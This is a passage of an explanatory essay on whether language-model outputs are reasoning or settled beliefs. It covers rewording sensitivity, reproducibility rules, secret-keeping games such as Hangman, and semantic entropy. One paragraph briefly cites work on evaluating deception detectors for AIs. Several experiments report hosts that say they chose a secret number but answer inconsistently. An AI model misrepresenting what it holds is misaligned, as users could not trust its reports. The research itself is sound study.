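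Other studies find small effects on average accuracy. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the 30 problems of a 2026 maths competition lowered a large model's score from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem, and a small model's from 80% to 70%, a difference of three. *OmniCoT* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about panoramic images, used more than 12,000 paraphrased questions and found that accuracy shifted by less than 1.5 points for all six models.

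However, stable averages can hide many individual changes. In the line-up task, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original prompts and 72% on the reworded ones, but it got exactly one of the two right on about a third of the pairs. *OmniCoT*'s averages therefore can't show whether its models gave the same answers to the same questions.

Reasoning does not always make a model less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models score how well recorded behaviour carried out an instruction, and tested whether rewording the instruction changed the scores. Switching reasoning on made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

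Sensitivity to rewording is better evidence against a model's reasoning than variation between runs, because it shows that the model's answers depend on something irrelevant, and changing the sampler can't remove that dependence. But this sensitivity also varies in degree. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning changed its answer on fewer than one pair in 50, so it is hard to argue that the wording, rather than the order of the people, determined its answers.

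### Randomness without random sampling

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give randomness a larger role. They focus on abduction, or inferring a likely explanation from evidence, such as rain from a wet lawn. They argue that language models produce text that looks like abduction without performing any, because the models are fundamentally "stochastic", or random. They consider even greedy decoding "effectively" stochastic, because training starts from random weights and produces a model that encodes frequencies and correlations in text.

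A model with random sampling is stochastic in that its output can vary. Calling a model with greedy decoding stochastic because of how its developers made it changes the meaning of the word. Suppose someone trains a small network from random starting weights until it adds any pair of two-digit numbers correctly. The network would be stochastic in this second sense, but it would return 91 for 45 + 46 every time. Chance also plays a part in how human brains develop, so a random origin is little evidence of whether the finished system can reason.

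Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that randomness depends on the level of description. They imagine a man called Jones who wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to everyone else, but anyone who saw the coin could predict them. They make the same point about seeds, as does Simmons. But whether a model reasons surely can't depend on whether an observer knows the seed.

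Most of Floridi and colleagues' objections would apply just as much to a model that gave the same answer every time. If a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then pick the battery. Floridi and colleagues think that the model has only reproduced the way people write about car trouble, and that it has no contact with cars, no notion of truth and no awareness of what it doesn't know. They add that models propose explanations but don't test them unless another system does it for them.

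Some of Floridi and colleagues' claims can be tested. They attribute good results on reasoning tests to matching familiar templates, and expect models to fail when the format changes slightly. The results for GPT-4.1 partly support this, but those for GPT-5.4 with reasoning count against it, at least for simple orderings. Their remark that a language model "proves nothing" is harder to defend after the computer-checked proofs of 2026, although a defender could still argue that the checker did the testing. They wrote when GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's most successful model, and they acknowledge that new approaches could make their analysis outdated.

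### Whether imitated reasoning counts

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite position. They accept that early language models were "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them, but they reject that description for reasoning models, which can notice errors in their own steps and try again. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be "purely behavioral". On this account, a system that solves new problems by imitating the steps of reasoning is reasoning, even if it doesn't understand the concepts involved.

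Kempt and Lavie compare imitated reasoning in language models with how people learn. Children copy other people's ways of reasoning before they grasp the principles, and adults use rules of thumb they couldn't justify. They still expect the models' imitated reasoning to be brittle, because the models lack common sense and contact with the physical world.

On their account, variation between attempts also doesn't rule out reasoning, because the attempts don't have to match. Someone who solves a problem in different ways on different days has still solved it both times.

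The problem with a "purely behavioral" test is that Block's machine seems to pass it. If the machine stored step-by-step solutions to every problem, it would behave just like a reasoner. Kempt and Lavie could reply that it produces no new information, since every solution was already in the table. That is a good reply, but it depends on how the machine gets its answers, so behaviour alone can't be the whole test. The reply also favors counting language models as reasoners, because a network far too small to store an answer to every possible question must be computing many of its answers rather than looking them up.

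### Reproducibility and accountability

People can have good reasons to require the same answer every time without holding any view about reasoning. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that language models are the wrong tool for decisions such as setting insurance reserves or allocating capital. One of their four objections is that the answers aren't reproducible. They call a system reproducible if fixing its input, configuration and release version also fixes its output. They want an answer that will be the same tomorrow and that an independent party can reconstruct.

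They support this with rules from several sectors. Guidance for US banks calls for enough documentation that a third party could understand and replicate a model. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems. The banking guidance comes closest to requiring reproducibility. Logging is a different requirement, because a log shows what a system answered on a particular day and which data it used, even if the system would answer differently now. Courts keep records for the same purpose, and nobody expects a judge to repeat a ruling word for word.

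A language model can also meet their definition. With a fixed version, a fixed seed or greedy decoding, and deterministic arithmetic, its output depends only on the things they list. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that temperature zero gives a fixed result on a deterministic system, but reply that a chain of thought may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. That is a serious problem for an auditor, but it concerns explanation, and a reproducible model could have it too. In practice, the objection about determinism has more force for customers of commercial services, who usually can't fix the seed or the arithmetic, or keep an old version running.

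All three authors have ties to Duo Dimensio, a company that pursues the alternative they recommend. In this alternative, a model trained directly on a company's data makes the decision, and the language model only turns a user's question into a query and describes the result. Answers could still vary, because two runs could turn the same question into different queries. Their main example is a system that detects intruders in computer networks. Its decisions are auditable partly because it keeps a permanent record of the network's state, the action taken, the version of the decision rule and the evidence cited. A system with some randomness could keep the same kind of record.

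Reproducibility wouldn't guarantee fairness. Suppose two people with the same medical history and income apply for insurance and describe their circumstances in different words. A deterministic model gives each person the same decision every time they submit the same description, but one person's decision may still differ from the other's. To treat applicants equally, an insurer would need decisions that don't change with rewording more than it would need identical replies to identical prompts.

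### People who judge the same evidence twice

If reasoning required reaching the same conclusion from the same evidence every time, careful human experts would often not count as reasoning. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints each that they had already compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion.

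Noise makes human choices vary most when the options are nearly equal. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review experiments in which people chose between two gambles and later saw the same pair again. When the gambles had similar value, people reversed about 25% of their choices. They reversed only 2.4% in one study and 5.5% in another when one gamble was plainly better, such as a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 compared with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Models 1 and 3 in the prime number example differ in much the same way.

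In 2016, Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues tested whether the noise in people's choices arises in the reasoning itself or before or after it, through poor eyesight or a slip of the finger. Participants saw a series of tilted patterns, combined the evidence from them and chose a category. Some series were repeated, so the researchers could compare responses to identical series and separate random variation from consistent mistakes. Sanborn and colleagues report that two thirds of the noise in people's behaviour came from randomness in the inference itself.

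The noise in a person's answers doesn't show which method they are using. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* distinguishes between following a wrong strategy and carrying out a strategy imprecisely. It recommends testing for each separately, because someone can follow the right method sloppily or a crude rule of thumb exactly. Running a language model repeatedly on the same prompt mainly measures the noise. Other tests are needed to find out which method the model uses, such as changing the relevant facts and checking whether its answers change as they should.

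Sanborn and colleagues go further and suggest that thinking needs randomness. In their theory, the brain samples possible explanations of what it sees because it can't work out the probability of every one. It starts with one hypothesis, perhaps that the animal in a picture is a cheetah, makes a small random change, perhaps to a leopard, and tends to keep whichever is more probable. Karan and Du used the same family of methods to sharpen a model's output. Edward Vul and colleagues have argued that deciding from very few such samples can be sensible, because collecting more takes time. If theories like these are right, a person asked the same question again will draw different samples and sometimes give a different answer.

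The theories are still unproven, and the resemblance to language models is loose. In Sanborn and colleagues' account, the brain samples hypotheses and can combine several before it responds, for instance by counting how many support each option. A language model samples tokens, and a single answer is one draw from its distribution. Taking a majority vote over several runs is closer to what they describe.

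Human answers also depend on earlier ones. In one experiment, people tried to tap a key a thousand times at three-second intervals, without feedback. The error in one estimate could be related to errors made much earlier. Separate runs of a model with fresh random numbers are not connected in this way, because nothing carries over from one run to the next unless the service stores it.

Memory makes people look more consistent than their judgement alone would. Someone who hears the same question twice in an hour may repeat the first answer. The fingerprint study reduced this effect by waiting seven months, but in that time the examiners may have gained experience or changed their standards. Researchers can rerun a model from the same state, but they can't return a person to an earlier one. Some of the human variation could therefore come from changes in the person between tests, which repeated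 runs of a model exclude.

People also try to make their answers consistent, although they may not know how unreliable their judgement is. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) argues from six experiments that people overlook the noise they add when they combine several pieces of information. But a fingerprint examiner who learned that they had given two incompatible verdicts on the same prints would normally look at the prints again and settle on one. When two separate runs of a model contradict each other, neither has access to the other's answer, so the model can't compare them until a user or another program puts both into one prompt.

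## Whether a sampled answer is a view the system holds

A system could reason well and still hold no settled view, just as a barrister can argue soundly for either side of a case without believing in either. When a chatbot writes "I think the appellant should win", random sampling gives a reason to doubt that it held this opinion before writing the sentence, because another sample could have produced the opposite sentence.

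### The twenty-questions test

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate the doubt about whether a sampled answer is a view the system holds. A user asks a model to think of an object without naming it, the model says it has, and the user tries to identify the object by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the model answers that the object isn't alive, is made of metal and fits in one hand. The user gives up and asks what it was, and the model says "a key". If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model may say "a coin", and the next time "a spoon", both of which also fit the earlier answers.

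A person who had thought of a key would say "key" every time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never chose an object and only made each answer fit the ones before it. They argue this from how language models work and report no data.

The argument is strong because the network's only input is the text so far, which contains the claim to have thought of an object but doesn't name one. Two runs with the same text up to the final question are therefore in the same state (apart from rounding), so nothing in them could make "key" the true answer in one and "coin" in the other.

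However, the test shows only that the model hadn't chosen an object during the conversation, not that models hold no views at all. If a user asks for the capital of France and keeps regenerating the reply, a good model will say "Paris" practically every time, because its training has settled the answer. A secret object is unusual because it should differ from game to game. Shanahan and colleagues compare the missing object to a missing character and say it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs, but the game is only an analogy for that much broader claim.

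The test also doesn't rule out that the model is reasoning. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), a paper about playing the game with students, compares the model's behaviour to a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. In Wheeler's version, the people answering agree in secret not to pick a word, and each may say yes or no freely, as long as some object still fits all the answers. They have to reason to keep their answers consistent, even though there is no chosen word to reveal.

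Greedy decoding would hide the fact that the model had not chosen an object, because regenerating the last reply would normally give the same object every time. To detect this, researchers have to ask different questions and see whether the answers still fit a single object.

### Games that need a secret

In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model can't host the game properly if its only input is the visible conversation. Suppose the clues are "c _ t" and the player guesses A. The host should say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "cut". The visible text is the same in both cases, so the model says yes with the same probability and can't reliably answer correctly in both.

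The proof doesn't cover a model that picks "cat" in every game. Such a model could answer consistently without writing anything down, because its weights would determine the word. A model whose choice differs between games can't keep to it without storing it somewhere.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open-weight models. After four turns, they split each game into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to name its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the clues, testing one candidate per branch. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had named and reject the other four. The models passed in only 2% to 12% of games when they couldn't see their earlier reasoning. Some rejected every candidate, including their own word, and others confirmed several.

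Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has one number in mind and answers truthfully, its chances of saying yes to the ten questions must add up to 1, whichever numbers it prefers. For most of the 17 models (all now old), the total was close to 0 because they said no to almost every question.

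One version of GPT-4o had a nearly perfect total of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence. When the researchers changed the range to 1 to 3, the total rose to 2.18, and with a range of 1 to 20 it fell to 0.08.

Current products can fail too. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) describe five games of Bulls and Cows they played in November 2026 with ChatGPT's voice mode as host. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but its answers contradicted each other by the seventh turn at the latest. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The researchers guessed it, and ChatGPT said that only two digits were right. At the end of four games, it named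 a number that contradicted most of its answers. At the end of the other game, it said it had forgotten the number.

Five games are a small sample, and contradictions are an imperfect sign of whether a host has a secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had no number and gave each answer as if it had just drawn one of the remaining possibilities at random. It never contradicted itself, and players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host, so nobody could have distinguished the two hosts by looking at the games.

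A model can contradict itself in a guessing game even when it is told the secret object. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradictions in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step, the figure rose only to 21%. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had a cause other than the lack of a fixed object, such as errors in the comparisons.

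### Writing the choice down

Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could easily avoid the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue. When Baldelli and colleagues let models keep their private chains of thought between turns, pass rates in Hangman rose to 82%–98%. In another game, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis, pass rates rose from 2%–26% to 16%–82%, though one model barely improved. A private notepad, usually under 100 tokens, often worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning.

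Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two open-weight models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. But when the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. The models could therefore report a secret choice when one existed, which suggests that they had not made one in the first test.

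A chain of thought helps only if the model makes its choice there early enough. In another test by Huang and colleagues, models had to think of four numbers and then follow instructions to copy, move and discard them. As in a card trick, the last number left always equals one set aside earlier. Models answering without a chain of thought got this right between 0% and 26% of the time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right in all 150 trials. R1's success shows that it could calculate a consistent answer, but it could have invented its four numbers after the last question and then worked through every step.

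Reasoning models mostly did badly in the 1-to-10 game. Huang and colleagues apparently supplied the reply "I've thought of an integer" themselves, so the models would have had no chance to write down a number before the question.

Whether a model can keep a secret therefore depends partly on whether the service that runs it keeps the model's earlier reasoning. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many services discard this reasoning after each turn, though newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers pass it back to the model. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps it.

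Random sampling doesn't prevent a model from keeping a choice, and can be how it makes one. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, the sampler picked an option and a program added it to the text. The model's later answers favoured that option in about 99% of cases.

### Whether sampling is choosing

A stored number is a commitment only in a weak sense. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, has a much stronger sense in mind, in which agents treat their actions as their own and can answer for them. The argument is about moral responsibility:

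1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

Intentionality, in philosophy, means being about something. When someone sees a dog in a yard, their thought is about the dog, and its intentionality is intrinsic because the thought means something to them. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Self-attributed action means taking an action as one's own, as when someone recognises that they have broken their own promise.

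Sampling is only a minor part of this argument. Keshet says that a random draw makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author, because the draw involves no endorsement or commitment. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks varied outputs are a sign of free choice, but it doesn't establish the fourth premise. A thermometer always gives the same reading at the same temperature, yet it lacks the endorsement and commitment that Keshet requires. A language model with greedy decoding would fail the same test, so making a model deterministic wouldn't answer the argument.

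The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Keshet supports mainly by saying that models learn to predict the next token, so training rewards them for matching patterns in language rather than for saying what is true. Keshet also writes that sampling isn't used in training, but developers now train reasoning models by sampling answers and rewarding the correct ones, so truth does matter in training, at least in maths and programming. Keshet could reply that rewarding a correct answer still doesn't make it mean anything to the model.

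A system could also have beliefs without being morally responsible. A dog can believe there is food in its bowl, but few people would blame it for being wrong. Still, if models lack intrinsic intentionality, they presumably lack beliefs in Keshet's sense.

Functionalists reject this way of deciding the question. They define a mental state by its causes and effects. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that seeing rain tends to cause, and that leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. On this view, a state inside a model that has the right causes and effects is a belief, and needs nothing more to be meaningful. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists can also require the right internal organisation, which would exclude Block's machine with its stored replies, and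 Keshet's answer barely addresses this stronger version.

Another reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On this view, the system has those beliefs if the predictions work well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews a range of theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all suggest that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have both. Keshet accepts that such predictions are useful but denies that treating a system as if it had beliefs shows that it has them.

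Whether a sampled answer is a view the system holds depends on what counts as a belief, so repeating a prompt can't settle the question. But experiments can test whether assuming that a model has beliefs helps predict what it will do.

### Whether unrepeatable computation matters

Keshet thinks random variation adds nothing to agency, but Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, suggest it could help make genuine "sense-making" possible. By this they mean the way a living thing finds its surroundings meaningful because it has to stay alive in them.

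They argue that a deterministic system's starting conditions and rules fix everything it does, so meaning can't make a difference. They also argue that a program has nothing to lose if anyone can restart it and rerun it exactly. They think large language models are becoming less like this, because rounding errors and the arbitrary order of calculations on parallel hardware make each run unrepeatable, and the network amplifies the small differences. They accept that randomness isn't enough by itself, and propose testing whether it can be removed without affecting the system's behaviour. If it can, they conclude that it has no constructive role.

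Batch-invariant arithmetic makes it possible to apply this test. It made Thinking Machines' answers about Richard Feynman identical, but if losing that variation counted as a change in behaviour, every random system would pass. Rounding noise should pass only if removing it makes the answers less sensible or less suited to the prompt. There is no sign that it did, and in Zhang and colleagues' training experiment, removing the rounding differences even improved accuracy. Rounding noise therefore seems to fail the test. It is also more repeatable than Karelin and colleagues suppose, since rerunning the same batch usually gives the same result.

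The sampler's randomness is more useful, because varied attempts can escape loops and find proofs. But a fixed seed gives the same variety and lets anyone repeat it exactly, so the benefit doesn't come from unrepeatability. Karelin and colleagues say that complete determinism may be impractical for the largest models. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that the remaining noise is useful.

The claim that determinism leaves no room for meaning is doubtful too. If someone crosses the road because they are afraid of a dog, their fear explains the crossing, even if the laws of physics made both inevitable.

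### Belief as a property of the distribution

A single sampled answer can differ from the answer the model gave the highest probability. In one experiment, Shkolnikov gave models a log with seven warnings and asked questions such as whether it had more than five. The models usually gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one, but when the sampler's settings still allowed the false answer, it came up about one time in five. It would be strange to call "no" the model's view when the model gave "yes" a higher probability.

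One alternative is to ascribe beliefs based on the whole distribution of answers, most simply by treating the share of runs that give an answer as the strength of the belief. But someone who is 70% sure of the right answer to a quiz question should give that answer every time, not 70% of the time, so the frequency of an answer can differ a great deal from the strength of the belief behind it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which each output reflects imperfectly. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

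ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

P is the probability that the model says yes. The number β controls how sharply its choices respond to the belief, and α shifts the point at which it switches from no to yes. With α = 0 and β = 4, for example, the formula gives:

| Belief (z) | Chance of saying yes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 97% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

A model with a steady belief of 0.6 would therefore say no in about one run in six, although its belief had not changed.

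Smolin and Wilder tested the idea on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts about each case, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Small models did much worse. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

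This is the kind of evidence that the intentional stance requires. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that models have beliefs.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a different worry, that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. A model may also treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The model's own reasoning can change its answers even when the prompt stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five chains of thought about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the chains of thought.

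It can make sense to ascribe one belief to the model and another to a particular run. Before the chain of thought, the spread of possible answers reflects the weights and the prompt. Once the model has argued against one player in a run of the werewolf game, its later answers in that run may consistently accuse that player, while its answers in another run consistently accuse someone else. Each run then has a fairly settled view, but the model in general doesn't hold either one.

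### Semantic entropy

To measure how settled a model's answers are, researchers need to ignore differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a similar tool. They then calculate entropy with the same formula as for tokens, except that each p is a group's share of the answers.

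One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that ten answers, all worded differently, fall into these groups (the numbers are invented):

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target is KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 |
| The target is KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 |
| The target is EGFR | 1 | 0.1 |

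The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they all meant different things. Counting each wording separately would give 2.30 in all three cases.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method groups two answers only if each implies the other, and the year doesn't imply the full date, so it counted these as different answers and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

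Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for a measure that didn't group answers by meaning. The models are now old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

High semantic entropy has more than one possible explanation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But a model could have a stable belief that two answers are equally likely, and give either one when it has to choose. Asking for a probability can help distinguish these cases, because a model that gives "about 50%" in every run has a settled view of how uncertain the answer is.

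An answer can have low semantic entropy and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method can't catch errors a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception it learned in training. If all ten answers repeat the misconception, the semantic entropy is 0. On the functionalist and intentional-stance accounts, such a model may well hold a settled but false belief.
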